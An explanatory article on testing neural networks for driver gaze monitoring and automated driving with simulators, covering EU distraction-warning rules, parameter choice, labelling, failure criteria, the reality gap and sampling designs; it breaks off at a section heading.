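# Simulator-based testing of neural networks for driver monitoring and automated driving

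## What simulator-based testing of a perception network is, and why it is done

A perception network is a deep neural network that turns camera or other sensor data into a statement about the scene, such as that the driver is looking down to the left or that a pedestrian stands 25 metres ahead. Simulator-based testing measures how often the network is wrong on software-generated images. The tester chooses the conditions of each image, such as head angle, light, weather or distance. The software builds the scene from those values, so the correct answer is already known. Car makers and their suppliers use the method because real test images are expensive to collect and tend to include few examples of the conditions in which a network fails.

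The method is used in cars for driver monitoring and automated driving. For driver monitoring, a small camera in the cabin films the driver's face, and the network estimates where the driver is looking, how the head is turned or how far the eyelids have closed. For automated driving, a camera behind the windscreen films the road, and the network finds lanes, vehicles and pedestrians for the software that brakes or steers.

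### What the network puts out, and what an average hides

A classifier scores each of a fixed set of answers, and the software takes the answer with the highest score. A regression network produces a number, such as a gaze angle in degrees. A road detector typically produces boxes around objects, each with a class and a confidence. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) describes a cabin system under development at the sensor supplier IEE. One network finds facial landmarks so that software can crop the eyes from the image, and two more, one for each eye, sort the gaze into eight classes from TopLeft to BottomRight.

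Testers usually judge such a network by running it on a set of real images and reporting the percentage it gets right. Suppose the set holds 10,000 images, of which 200 show a head turned far to the side, and the network is right on 97 per cent of the ordinary images but only 40 per cent of the turned heads. It then gets 9,506 plus 80 images right, or 95.9 per cent. The turned heads lower the average by only about one point, even though the network is wrong more often than right when a driver turns towards the passenger. The tester cannot always break the figure down by head angle and light, because photographs seldom come with a record of them.

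Simulated image sets can also contain too few examples of extreme head angles. UnityEyes, a program that renders pictures of the eye region, draws the horizontal head angle uniformly between 160 degrees (turned right) and 220 degrees (turned left). Only about one image in fifteen falls within two degrees of either end, where one eye is barely visible. Fahmy and colleagues warn that a network may have high average accuracy on such a set and still be unsafe when the driver turns their head. It helps to know the head angle of every image and to report failures by angle.

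### The European duty to warn distracted drivers

For the cabin camera, these failures now also matter legally. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires motor vehicles to have an advanced driver distraction warning, a system that helps drivers keep their attention on the traffic and warns them when they are distracted. Authorities have had to refuse approval to new vehicle types without one since 7 July 2024, and new vehicles without one cannot be registered since 7 July 2026. The European Commission's announcement the next day, *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026), describes the change for passenger cars and vans, but the regulation's annex also lists buses and lorries. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) gives makers of small series and special-purpose vehicles two more years.

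A distraction warning system has to follow the driver's gaze, and a camera is the obvious means, although EU law does not prescribe a camera or a neural network. The recitals of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation … of 13.7.2023 supplementing Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2023) call for technology-neutral requirements and limit them, for now, to long visual distraction. Under the *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/…* (2023), the system must warn the driver at 50 km/h or more after 3.5 seconds of looking into a zone that begins 30 degrees below eye level. At lower speeds, down to 20 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. Small gaze errors matter near the zone's boundary. If a driver looks 33 degrees down and the network's estimate is five degrees too high, the system places the gaze outside the zone and does not count that time towards a warning.

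The official spot check covers few conditions. At least one test driver, by default without glasses, hat or facial hair, looks at points in up to fourteen zones of the cabin (such as the knees, lap, glove box and infotainment display), once at a lower speed and once at a higher one. With one point in each of fourteen zones, that makes 28 measurements, or 56 if daylight affects the system and the testers must repeat the series at night. The manufacturer must supply the rest of the evidence, including repeated tests with human drivers who represent the driving population, and must document the limits of any driving simulator it used for validation. The rules may also spread beyond Europe, because GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026) lists a proposal for a UN regulation based on the EU text.

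### One simulated test from end to end

For example, to test the IEE gaze classifier with UnityEyes, the tester first sets the simulator's parameters, such as a gaze angle of 95 degrees and a head angle of 205 degrees. The simulator renders an eye image from these values. A short script then derives the label, which is the correct answer for that image. Fahmy and colleagues assigned the label TopCenter to every gaze angle between 67.5 and 112.5 degrees, so this image is labeled TopCenter without anyone having to look at it. The tester runs the network on the image and compares its output with the label. If the output is TopLeft, the test has found a failure. Finally, the script stores the parameter values, label, output and verdict in one row of a table.

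For a network that outputs a number, the comparison needs a tolerance. In *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) count a failure when the output differs from the true value by more than a threshold set by a domain expert. In an automated driving test, for example, a tester might place a pedestrian 25 metres ahead at dusk and allow an error of 2.5 metres, so an estimate of 31 metres would fail. The tester must set the tolerance before the test; otherwise the failure rate becomes subjective.

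One image proves little, so the tester repeats the loop thousands of times. In a sweep, the tester chooses the parameter values in advance, either on a grid or at random. In search-based testing, an optimiser uses the results so far to pick the next values, to find failures sooner. With either method, the tester hopes to find failure regions, which are sets of parameter values where the network fails much more often than elsewhere. The 2022 paper by Fahmy and colleagues gives the example of gaze estimation, which fails when the head turns by more than 60 degrees and the light comes from an angle above 45 degrees, because both eyes are then barely visible and in shadow.

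The testing described so far is offline, meaning that the images are fixed and the network's outputs do not affect the scene. In a closed-loop test, the outputs steer a vehicle. If the network places the lane 20 centimetres too far to the left, the car drifts left and the next image shows the road from the new position, so errors can build up or cancel out. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, uses this feedback to distinguish closed-loop execution from the processing of recorded inputs.

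### Why testers simulate, and where each reason gives out

The most obvious reason to test in a simulator is that labels for real images are hard to obtain. An annotator can draw a box around a pedestrian but cannot read a gaze angle off a photograph. Researchers therefore ask people to look at known points, as in *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (2026), where participants worked through a series of calibration targets. The resulting label records where the participant was supposed to look, which is not quite the same as where the eye pointed. Edwards (2023), in *Do not believe your eyes*, a white paper from the driver-monitoring supplier Seeing Machines, describes an industrial process that uses instrumented vehicles, actors and directors, and frame-by-frame annotation, followed by several independent reviewers to catch mistakes.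 By contrast, Fahmy and colleagues report that a simulator yields hundreds of labelled images in a few hours.

Those labels are exact only for the virtual eye. Edwards writes that every face generator Seeing Machines evaluated used one fixed eyeball, whereas real eyeballs vary, and differences as small as a few millimetres can matter for eye tracking. A network's output can therefore match a simulated label perfectly and still be inaccurate for a driver whose eyes have a different shape.

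Simulation also gives access to conditions that are dangerous or rare. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres on real roads to show, with statistical confidence, that an automated car causes no more deaths than human drivers do. That driving would also expose other road users to the failures it was meant to find. Testing drowsy drivers on a motorway would be dangerous too. However, a tester can only simulate what somebody has already measured. Edwards wrote in 2023 that how blinking changes with lack of sleep was still a research topic, and that synthetic data systems offered only basic blinks. Simulation also does not measure exposure, meaning how often a combination of conditions occurs in real use. It may show that the network fails on 60 per cent of images with a turned head and a shadow across the face, but finding out how often drivers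 meet that combination requires other data.

A third reason to use a simulator is that it can change one factor while holding the others constant. In real recordings, a driver who turns their head also changes the light on the face and the visible part of the eyes, and nobody can separate the effects afterwards. *Blinking Beyond EAR* (2025), a study of drowsiness detection, used a scene in the 3D program Blender with one avatar, one light and one camera. It held the eyelid angle constant and moved the camera around the head, so any change in the measured angle was an error due to viewpoint. The result was shown only for that avatar. Varying one factor at a time can also miss failures that occur only when two factors combine. In the illustration where failure requires the head to be beyond 60 degrees and the light above 45, a tester who left the light at 20 degrees could turn the head through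 its whole range and find no failures.

Privacy is a particular concern for cabin cameras. European Union regulation requires manufacturers to design distraction warning systems that delete their data immediately after processing and never give third parties access to it, so customers' cars are a poor source of test images. Rendered faces avoid this problem because they do not belong to real people. However, suppliers derive their face generators from scans or photographs of real people, and Edwards complains that they keep these collections secret for commercial reasons, so a buyer usually cannot check them for bias in age, sex or ethnicity.

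Finally, a simulated test is easy to repeat. Each new version of the software or change to the hardware may need fresh evidence. Edwards warns that moving a camera within the cabin can invalidate part or all of a recorded video database, and small changes to the optics go on throughout a project. With a simulator that models the camera properly, the tester can render the same scenes again from the new position. However, some simulators are non-deterministic, so two runs with identical settings can end differently. A tester who sees a new failure after an update should first check whether the old version also produces it. A fixed set of test images also becomes less reliable as a test if engineers keep adjusting the network until it passes them.

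### Training images and test images

Developers use synthetic images both to train a network and to test it, and the two uses call for different standards. Training changes the network's internal weights, so unrealistic training images make the network worse, but a sound test will reveal the problem. Unrealistic test images leave the network unchanged but make the measurement of its performance wrong, and developers may not discover the error until the cars are on the road.

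Fahmy and colleagues observed in 2022 that developers increasingly train on simulator images and keep the scarce real ones for fine-tuning and testing. Simulator-based testing uses simulator images for testing too. A network trained on one simulator may learn details specific to it, such as how it draws eyelashes, and then pass a test on images that share them. Edwards therefore wants the faces, cabins and other varied conditions always to differ between training and validation data. He also says that real images must remain the main basis of validation, and that a separate study for each product feature must justify any synthetic share. His company, Seeing Machines, has a commercial interest in synthetic data through its partnership with Devant, a firm that produces it, so his cautions are more credible than his enthusiasm.

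### The reality gap

The reality gap is the difference between what happens in simulation and in the corresponding real situation. It matters to a tester when it changes a test result, so that a network passes in simulation but would fail in reality, or the reverse.

| | The network fails in reality | The network is right in reality |
|---|---|---|
| **It fails in simulation** | Failure in both | Simulated-only failure |
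| **It is right in simulation** | Missed failure | Correct in both |

A simulated-only failure occurs in simulation but not in the matching real situation. A rendering artefact, such as oddly smooth skin or a road marking with the wrong texture, causes the network to fail, and engineers spend time on a defect that the product does not have. Lambertenghi and colleagues call this a false alarm. A missed failure occurs in reality but not in the matching simulated situation. It arises when the simulation is easier for the network than reality, and it results in what they call false confidence. Edwards considers this the usual fault of synthetic cabin images, which are too clean and lack the noise of a real sensor, so they make the errors look smaller than they are.

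Missed failures are the harder of the two to find. A test produces a list of failing images, and engineers can try to reproduce each one with a real driver or car. Missed failures are among the passing images, which are usually far more numerous and which nobody has a particular reason to check. Finding them requires real data gathered independently of the simulated results.

Visual inspection is a poor way to estimate the gap between simulated and real images. Cabin cameras commonly use near-infrared light, which penetrates the skin and gives it a soft glow that ordinary photographs do not show, and Edwards knew of no library of simulated materials that was correct at those wavelengths. A simulated image may therefore look right to a person but still be wrong in a way that affects the network, while an obvious visual difference may leave the network's output unchanged. Measuring the gap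 requires comparing the network's outputs on real and simulated images of matched situations. For a gaze network, the real images must have a known gaze angle, which makes them expensive to obtain.

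## Choosing the parameters, the labels and the failure criterion

Before rendering any images, the tester has to decide which parameters to vary, how to turn them into labels and how large an error counts as a failure. Each decision can change the failure rate while the network stays the same.

### What the simulators can vary

According to the University of Cambridge's instructions for UnityEyes, a user in interactive mode can move the camera and the eyeball with the mouse, but can only randomise the face and the lighting. Fahmy and colleagues also found no way to choose facial features when they generated their test images. But UnityEyes records many values with each image, including head angle, pupil size and light intensity, so a tester can sort the images afterwards. Fahmy and colleagues also calculated their own measures from the recorded outlines of the eye, such as the distance between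 the pupil and the lower eyelid.

IEE built its simulators on MakeHuman, a program for modelling human figures, and Blender. IEE-Faces has 13 parameters: three coordinates each for the camera's position, the camera's direction and the lamp's position, three head angles, and a choice of ready-made face. IEE-Humans has 23 parameters and produces more detailed images. However, it does not output key-points (marked positions on the face, such as the corners of the eyes), so Fahmy and colleagues could not use it for their key-point network. It is also slower, taking 100 seconds per image on their hardware, compared with 20 for IEE-Faces. At those speeds, generating 10,000 images on one machine would take 11.6 days with IEE-Humans and 2.3 days with IEE-Faces.

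A third IEE simulator, IEE-SIM, does supply key-points, 27 per face. In *Automatic Test Suite Generation for Key-Points Detection DNNs using Many-Objective Search*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) used it to test a network for gaze detection. IEE's engineers prepared the face models in advance to save time, and generating an image took about six seconds on a desktop computer.

Testers often use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, for road scenes. The tester picks a map, places vehicles and pedestrians, mounts cameras or other sensors on a car, and sets the sun's height, cloud, rain, puddles and fog. The weather settings change the images but not the grip of the tyres, so to test whether a car stops in time on a wet road, the tester has to lower the friction separately.

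| Simulator | Scene | What the tester can set | What has no separate setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnityEyes | Region around one eye | Camera and eyeball direction | Facial features |
| IEE-Faces | Face | Camera, lamp position, head angles, face model | Gaze direction, eyelids, skin tone, glasses |
| IEE-Humans | Face, in more detail | Lamp, camera height, head angles, age, gender, eye colour, freckles and other details | Gaze direction, eyelids, skin tone, glasses |
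| IEE-SIM | Face with 27 key-points | Head angles, light intensity, camera position, face model and others | Skin tone |
| CARLA | Roads and traffic | Map, road users, sensors, sun, weather | Effect of weather on grip |

### Turning a gaze angle into a label

The gaze angle in UnityEyes covers a full circle, which Fahmy and colleagues divide into eight classes of 45 degrees each, with TopCenter running from 67.5 to 112.5 degrees. Hardly anyone could tell apart two images rendered at 67 and 68 degrees with everything else the same, but only the second is labelled TopCenter. If the network classifies both as TopCenter, the test records one correct answer and one failure, although the failed image is only half a degree outside the class. By contrast, a network could misjudge an eye at 90 degrees by 20 degrees and still get the class right.

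Images near a border are common enough to affect the result. If gaze angles are spread evenly, 9 per cent of images lie within two degrees of one of the eight borders (32 of the 360 degrees). A network that is never more than two degrees out, with all errors in that range equally likely, would put a quarter of these images on the wrong side of the border and so fail on 2.2 per cent of the whole set. The real classifier failed on 5,371 of 132,630 images, or 4 per cent. These totals don't show how many of its failures arose only because the angles were divided into classes, but Fahmy and colleagues found groups of failing images with gaze angles close to a border.

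They attribute those groups to gaps in the training set, which retraining can fill. More training images may well help, but some errors will remain near the border wherever it lies, because images on either side of it are almost identical. It is safer to store each image's distance from the nearest border and to count separately the failures within, say, two degrees of it.

The eight classes also don't include an eye that looks straight ahead. The angle gives the direction the eye has turned but not how far, so an eye turned slightly above centre gets the same label as one turned fully upward. Fahmy and colleagues found one group of failures of this kind and another in which the eyes were closed. The remedy is to add the missing classes and train the network on them. Since drivers spend most of their time looking ahead, a tester should check for this gap before running any tests.

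Even an uncut gaze angle is an imperfect label for where a person is looking. UnityEyes defines gaze by the optical axis of the eye, as *Learning to Personalize in Appearance-Based Gaze Tracking* (2018) explains. This axis is roughly the line through the centres of the eyeball and the pupil. People look along a slightly different line because the sharpest part of the retina lies to one side of the axis. The offset is typically around five degrees and varies from person to person. Like differences in eyeball shape, it does not show up in a comparison with UnityEyes labels, so the system has to correct for it separately for each driver.

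### Labels for what the camera cannot see

A simulator has the position of everything in the scene, including things that do not appear in the image. If a driver's head turns 90 degrees to the right, for example, the right eye is hidden from a camera in front. Ul Haq and colleagues give such hidden key-points an empty label and calculate the error only over the visible ones, which avoids penalizing the network for points that are not in the image. But their network always outputs 27 positions, including one for the hidden eye, and the test ignores that position even though other software in the car might use it. If the product relies on the network to report that an eye is hidden, the test also needs a label for visibility.

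Shadow is harder to deal with. A mouth corner in deep shadow is still on the visible side of the face, so it keeps its label even if the image holds too little information to find it. Ul Haq and colleagues regard such errors as unavoidable and say that the system around the network must handle them, for example by ignoring key-points in shaded areas. However, it is not always obvious what is impossible to predict. Wood, Baltrušaitis and colleagues (2016) report in *Learning an Appearance-Based Gaze Estimator from One Million Synthesised Images* that their synthetic images made it possible to estimate gaze even with the pupil fully covered. A tester who discards every image with a hidden pupil may therefore lose cases that a better network would get right.

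Road scenes have the same problem, because CARLA can supply a box for every vehicle on the map, including one behind a building. If the tester's script projects all the boxes into the image, the detector appears to miss vehicles that were hidden from the camera. The script should use CARLA's depth or segmentation images to count how many pixels of each object are visible, and drop the objects with none. Partly hidden objects should stay in the test, because emergency braking systems are meant to handle cases such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van. It therefore makes sense to report misses by how much of the object was visible.

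Labels can also be wrong. IEE's engineers mark key-points by hand on the mesh, the net of points that gives the virtual face its shape, and the simulator then lays a skin texture over it. While examining failures, Ul Haq and colleagues discovered that the texture and mesh were misaligned, so the labels were not on the features they named, even though the engineers had validated the models carefully. An easy precaution is to draw the labels onto a few images of every face model, at several head angles, and check them before testing.

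### Deciding what counts as a failure

When every wrong class counts as a failure, confusing two neighbouring gaze classes counts the same as confusing up with down. If the product only has to detect whether the driver is looking at the road, the tester can also count the mistakes that would change that result.

For a regression network, the error measure matters as much as the threshold. Fahmy and colleagues count an image as a failure when the average key-point error reaches four pixels, a limit IEE's engineers suggested. Ul Haq and colleagues judge each key-point separately. They divide its error by the height or width of the face, whichever is larger, and call the error severe if the result is 0.05 or more, also on IEE's advice.

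An image can pass one of these criteria and fail the other. On a face 200 pixels high, 0.05 corresponds to ten pixels. If 26 key-points are two pixels out and the last, at the corner of an eye, is 50 pixels out, the average is 3.8 pixels. The image passes the four-pixel test but fails the separate test because of the eye corner. If all 27 key-points are five pixels out, the image fails on the average, although every key-point is within its own limit. Separate limits better suit a gaze system that crops the eyes from the image, because it depends on particular key-points.

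A small change to the error threshold can greatly change the number of failures. If a gaze network's errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of three degrees, 10,000 images give about 1,824 failures at a threshold of four degrees, 956 at five degrees and 455 at six. Ul Haq and colleagues report that other small thresholds barely changed their results, but they counted how many of the 27 key-points went severely wrong in at least one image, and one very large error is enough for that at any of those thresholds. A failure rate over thousands of ordinary images is much more sensitive to the threshold, so the tester should store the errors themselves and report the number of failures at several thresholds.

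The main error limit should be based on how the product uses the output. If the software starts counting at 27 degrees below eye level, three degrees before the European warning zone begins, an estimate can be up to three degrees too high without the system missing a driver who is looking into the zone. Estimates that are too low cause false warnings instead, so the limit doesn't need to be the same in both directions.

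Testing a detector requires a rule for matching predicted boxes to true ones. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size ten pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and cover 5,000, which gives 0.6. This detection passes at a limit of 0.5 and fails at 0.7, and road benchmarks use both limits. For a distant pedestrian whose box is 12 by 30 pixels, the same shift gives only 0.09. A fixed limit is therefore much stricter for distant objects, so a plot of failures against distance will partly reflect the criterion.

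An object with no matching box counts as missed, and a box with no matching object is a false detection. Both counts depend on the confidence cut-off, below which the software discards a box. A pedestrian found with a confidence of 0.45 counts as detected if the cut-off is 0.4 and missed if it is 0.5. The tester should use the cut-off set in the product and count both kinds of error, because lowering the cut-off to reduce misses usually adds false detections. Stating whether the failure rate is per object or per image also helps. If every image contains five pedestrians and the detector misses one in each, it misses 20 per cent of pedestrians but fails on 100 per cent of images.

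### Ranges and impossible combinations

The ranges should come from the conditions in which the product has to work. For a cabin camera, the seat's travel and drivers' heights determine where the head can be. Latitude limits the height of the sun, which at 50 degrees north never rises more than about 63 degrees above the horizon. In automated driving, engineers call the list of such conditions the operational design domain. Each entry, such as rain or night driving on motorways, should correspond to a parameter and a range.

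The range chosen for a parameter such as head angle limits which failures a test can find. Ul Haq and colleagues limited all three head angles to 30 degrees either way, to imitate realistic driving positions. Fahmy and colleagues tested a head-pose network with horizontal angles from about -88 to 74 degrees. A network that fails only when the head turns beyond 60 degrees would pass every test in the narrower range. Drivers turn their heads that far when they check a blind spot, for instance, and a test limited to 30 degrees does not cover those moments.

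The faces should also vary. Fahmy and colleagues trained their head-pose network on six virtual faces and tested it on a seventh. It was right on 94 per cent of the training images but only 44 per cent of the test images. Their gaze network, trained and tested on the same pool of UnityEyes faces, scored 97 per cent on the training images and 96 per cent on the test images. The two tasks differ in difficulty, so the new face does not explain the whole drop. Still, the 44 per cent comes from one virtual person, and thousands more images of that person would not show how well the network performs on others.

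Even when each parameter is within a sensible range, the combination can produce a scene that could never occur. IEE-Faces has six numbers for the camera's position and direction, and if a script draws them independently over wide ranges, many images will not show the face. The script can avoid this by choosing a mounting point on the dashboard and calculating the direction from there to the head. Some simulators give users less control. Fahmy and colleagues traced one group of gaze failures to unlikely face positions that they could not prevent in UnityEyes, and another to eyes opened abnormally wide. All of these failures counted towards the failure rate, although real drivers may rarely or never look like that.

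The tester can exclude impossible combinations before rendering, with rules that the script checks, or afterwards, by measuring the image, for example the gap between the eyelids. CARLA has separate settings for cloud, rain and puddles, so it can render a downpour from a clear sky, which a tester may reasonably exclude. Excluding puddles under a clear sky would be a mistake, because they are common after a shower and low sun on a wet road is a serious test for a camera. The tester should write the rules down before the test and record how many images each one removed. Otherwise it is too easy to dismiss a failure by declaring its image impossible.

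### Factors without a parameter

An analysis of failures by parameter can identify only factors that have a parameter. When Fahmy and colleagues grouped failing images by their likely cause, the images in two of the 17 groups for the head-pose network all showed white teeth. The training images showed no teeth, and white teeth stand out in grey images. Some failures of the drowsiness network involved narrow, almond-shaped eyes. Neither feature had a parameter, and a person had to look at the images to notice them.

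Testers can also mistake the effect of a fixed factor for the effect of one they vary. Ul Haq and colleagues varied only the head angles and the face model, and their analysis tied large errors at one mouth key-point to certain head angles. They then moved the lamp in one such image and confirmed that the cause was a shadow.

Skin tone is a particular problem because testers can change it in IEE-SIM only by choosing a different face model. Model 9, for example, has brown skin, a broad face, an aquiline nose and an uneven mouth. If the network does worse on that model, the test cannot show which of these features is responsible. To find out, the tester would have to render the same face with several skin tones, then repeat with other faces.

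Skin colour in ordinary light is also an incomplete guide to how skin looks to a near-infrared camera. The IEE simulator in Fahmy and colleagues' 2020 experiments produced grey images to imitate car cameras, but grey images differ from near-infrared ones, in which brown irises, for example, look much lighter. More specialised simulators exist for eyes. *RIT-Eyes* (Nair, Yang and colleagues, 2020) renders simulated infrared images alongside colour ones and labels each pixel of the eye as pupil, iris or white. The generator in *Digitally Prototype Your Eye Tracker* (2025) builds on recordings of real people, but these cover only the right eye and only 850 nanometres. Skin reflects infrared light differently from person to person, and the generator cannot go beyond the people recorded. Many cabin cameras work at 940 nanometres, so a tester would have to check whether its results hold at that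 wavelength.

Infrared lamps also leave glints, small bright reflections, on the eye. UnityEyes did not supply these in the form needed for *Learning to Personalize in Appearance-Based Gaze Tracking*, which describes adding glints to the UnityEyes images and reports a slight improvement in accuracy. Glasses are a further complication because their lenses also reflect the lamps. *Rendering refraction and reflection of eyeglasses for synthetic eye tracker images* (2015) extends an existing eye renderer with different glasses, so that a tester can measure how each lens affects the gaze estimate. IEE-Faces and IEE-Humans list no parameter for glasses, and the official European spot check also leaves them out by default, so a manufacturer could pass both kinds of test with very little evidence about drivers who wear glasses.

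Face masks raise a labelling question as well. The tester must decide whether the key-points on the covered nose and mouth keep their labels, which would penalise the network for missing points it cannot see, or become empty, which would leave its predictions for those points unchecked. If the simulator has no masks, the tests cannot reveal mask failures. Testers can find such gaps by listing each condition of use next to the parameter that represents it. Where a condition has no parameter, the manufacturer needs real images or a better simulator.

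## Sweeping the parameters to map where the network fails

After fixing the parameters, labels and failure criterion, the tester still has to choose which combinations of values to render. Rendering all of them is rarely possible. For example, IEE-Faces has 13 parameters, and five levels each make 5^13, or about 1.2 billion, combinations. At 20 seconds per image, one machine would take more than 770 years to render them all.

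*CosFly* (2026), which uses CARLA to generate images for drone navigation, varies only six of the simulator's weather and sun parameters: cloud, rain, fog density, the distance at which fog begins, and the height and compass direction of the sun. Five levels of each would make 15,625 combinations, which is manageable. But puddles stay at their default value, so a sweep over these six parameters could not find failures caused by reflections in puddles.

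### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester checks a gaze network at six yaw angles (how far the head is turned to the side) and four lighting angles, where 0 degrees means light from the front. For each of the 24 combinations, or cells, the script renders 200 images with random faces and gaze directions, 4,800 in all. The table gives the number of failures out of 200 in each cell.

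| Lighting angle | Yaw 0° | Yaw 15° | Yaw 30° | Yaw 45° | Yaw 60° | Yaw 75° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 20° | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 40° | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 11 | 27 |
| 60° | 4 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 46 | 82 |

The failure region is in the bottom right corner, where the head is turned and the light comes from the side. Fahmy and colleagues gave this combination as an example.

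### Changing one parameter at a time

The design that needs the fewest images changes one parameter at a time from a baseline. With a baseline of 0 degrees for both angles, the tester renders only the top row and the left column of the table, which is nine cells and 1,800 images. Turning the head alone gives at most 6 failures in 200 (3 per cent), and side light alone gives 4 (2 per cent). The two together give 82 (41 per cent), but this design never renders that combination. The tester could accurately report that neither factor causes many failures by itself, and a reader might well conclude that the network also works when the two are combined.

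The number of images grows slowly as parameters are added. For 13 parameters at five levels, the design needs 53 settings (the baseline plus four changes to each parameter). At 200 images per setting, that is 10,600 images, or about two and a half days of rendering with IEE-Faces. This design works well for finding parameters that matter on their own and for catching set-up mistakes before a larger sweep.

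The failures a sweep finds depend on its baseline. If the tester had started with the light at 60 degrees, turning the head would have exposed the failure region immediately. Repeating the sweep from several baselines, including difficult ones, would therefore improve the test with little extra effort.

### Full grids

A full grid renders every combination of the chosen levels, as in the table. It can reveal any interaction between its parameters if the failure region is wide enough to contain a grid point. But each added parameter multiplies the number of images. A third parameter with five levels would raise it from 4,800 to 24,000, and a fourth would raise it to 120,000.

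Testers usually respond by using fewer levels, which leaves gaps. If the sun dazzles the camera only when it is between 5 and 12 degrees above the horizon, a grid with levels at 0, 15 and 30 degrees will miss the problem.

Other gaps are deliberate. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) describes a set of CARLA images in which the object of interest is placed at up to six distances, from 5 to 50 metres. To keep the objects visible, the set includes night scenes for only one category, a lit vehicle indicator, so a map of failures by distance made from these images would show almost nothing about driving at night.

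### Random and Latin hypercube sampling

In a random sample, the script draws every parameter independently for each image. The tester chooses the number of images, which doesn't have to grow when a parameter is added. Suppose the network in the example fails mainly when yaw exceeds 60 degrees and the lighting angle exceeds 45 degrees. If the script draws yaw evenly from 0 to 75 degrees and the lighting angle evenly from 0 to 60, one image in twenty falls in that region (0.2 × 0.25). In a sample of 4,800 images, that is about 240, whether the simulator varies two parameters or 13.

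The tester can later sort the same images by any pair of parameters. Thirteen parameters form 78 pairs, and sorting 10,000 images into a five-by-five table for any pair puts about 400 in each cell. Random values also fall between the levels of a grid, so some images would have the sun between 5 and 12 degrees.

Random sampling works badly when a failure depends on many parameters at once. If a failure occurs only when each of five parameters lies within a particular fifth of its range, only one image in 3,125 meets the condition, and a sample of 10,000 would contain about three. If the network is also wrong on 2 per cent of other images, then even if it failed on all three, those failures would be hard to notice among about 200 others. Finding such regions calls for an optimiser, which the next section covers.

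Latin hypercube sampling spreads the values of each parameter more evenly than independent random draws. For 100 images, the script divides each parameter's range into 100 equal intervals, draws one value from each, and randomly combines the values across parameters, using each value once. Each yaw interval then holds exactly one image, whereas 100 independent draws would leave about 37 intervals empty. This helps most when rendering is slow and the sample is small. However, the method does not guarantee an even spread of combinations, so the largest yaw angles may by chance all be paired with light from the front. The tester also has to fix the number of images in advance, because adding a few later upsets the even spacing.

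### Covering every pair of values

A covering array is a short list of tests in which every value of each parameter appears at least once with every value of every other parameter. *A Tutorial on Sim-ATAV* (2019), a guide to a test framework for automated driving, gives an example with four starting speeds for the car, three starting positions and four pedestrian speeds. There are 48 possible combinations, but the array covers every pair of values in 16 tests. It omits some combinations of three values, such as a starting speed of 0, position 15 and a pedestrian speed of 2, so the array would miss a failure that occurs only with those three values.

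For 13 parameters at five levels each, an array that covers every pair of values needs at least 25 tests, and in practice a few dozen. The tester can also require every group of three or four values. As *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) explains, the array grows with the size of the group until it becomes the full grid. With only two parameters, as in the yaw and lighting example, covering every pair takes all 24 cells, so the design saves no tests.

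*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites evidence that testing inputs in combinations of two to four can find more than 90 per cent of software failures. That figure should not be applied to perception networks. A conventional program with a fault triggered by a combination of inputs tends to fail every time it receives that combination, but the gaze network in the example fails on only 41 per cent of images in its worst cell, so a single image with that pair of values would pass more often than not. It is better to render a batch of images for each test in the array, say 200, with random values for every parameter the array does not set.

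A test with 13 parameters contains 78 pairs of values. If the test produces many failures, any of those pairs could be responsible, so the tester has to vary them separately to find out which. The last two papers both note that testers typically add random sampling, since a failure may depend on more parameters than the array combines.

### How many images a cell needs

A failure rate from 200 images is an estimate. A common way to express its uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

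(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed failure rate, n is the number of images, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. For 6 failures in 200, the interval runs from 1.4 to 6.4 per cent. For 4 in 200, it runs from 0.8 to 5.0 per cent, so the example does not show whether a turned head or side light is worse on its own. For 82 in 200, it runs from 34 to 48 per cent, far above both.

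A cell with no failures does not prove safety either. If the true failure rate were 1.5 per cent, 200 images would still all pass about one time in twenty. As a rule of thumb, the highest rate compatible with zero failures is three divided by the number of images. To lower that limit to 0.1 per cent, the tester needs about 3,000 images in the cell.

The formula assumes that the images are independent. A tester learns less about drivers in general from 200 images of ten faces, 20 of each, than from 200 images of different faces, so the true uncertainty is wider than the formula gives. With 24 cells, about one of the 95 per cent intervals will miss the true rate by chance. If one cell looks worse than all its neighbours, the tester should render fresh images for it before looking for a cause.

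### Refining the grid near the border

Extra images are most useful where the failure rate changes. Suppose the tester wants to know where the rate passes 10 per cent. In the example, it does so between yaw angles of 45 and 60 degrees when the light is at 60 degrees, and between lighting angles of 40 and 60 degrees when yaw is at 60 degrees. In the last column, the cell at 40 degrees of light has a rate of 13.5 per cent, but its interval runs from 9.4 to 18.9 per cent. The true rate could therefore be above or below 10 per cent, so this cell should get extra images first.

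The tester then adds cells halfway between neighbours on opposite sides. If the 13.5 per cent holds up, there are four such pairs, and the four new cells require 800 images. Halving the spacing of the whole grid would require 53 new cells and 10,600 images, most of them in areas where the failure rate changes little. The tester should leave the added images out of the overall failure rate, because they were deliberately drawn from the difficult part of the grid.

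It is risky to test only two distant levels and assume a straight line between them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) measured how fog affects a network that detects drones. The lightest fog tested caused about a third of the total loss in detection accuracy, and adding more fog did less and less further harm. A tester who measured only clear air and dense fog and assumed a steady decline between them would have greatly underestimated the effect of light fog. The losses came from detections whose confidence fell below the cut-off, while the remaining boxes were still well placed.

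### Separating one factor from an interaction

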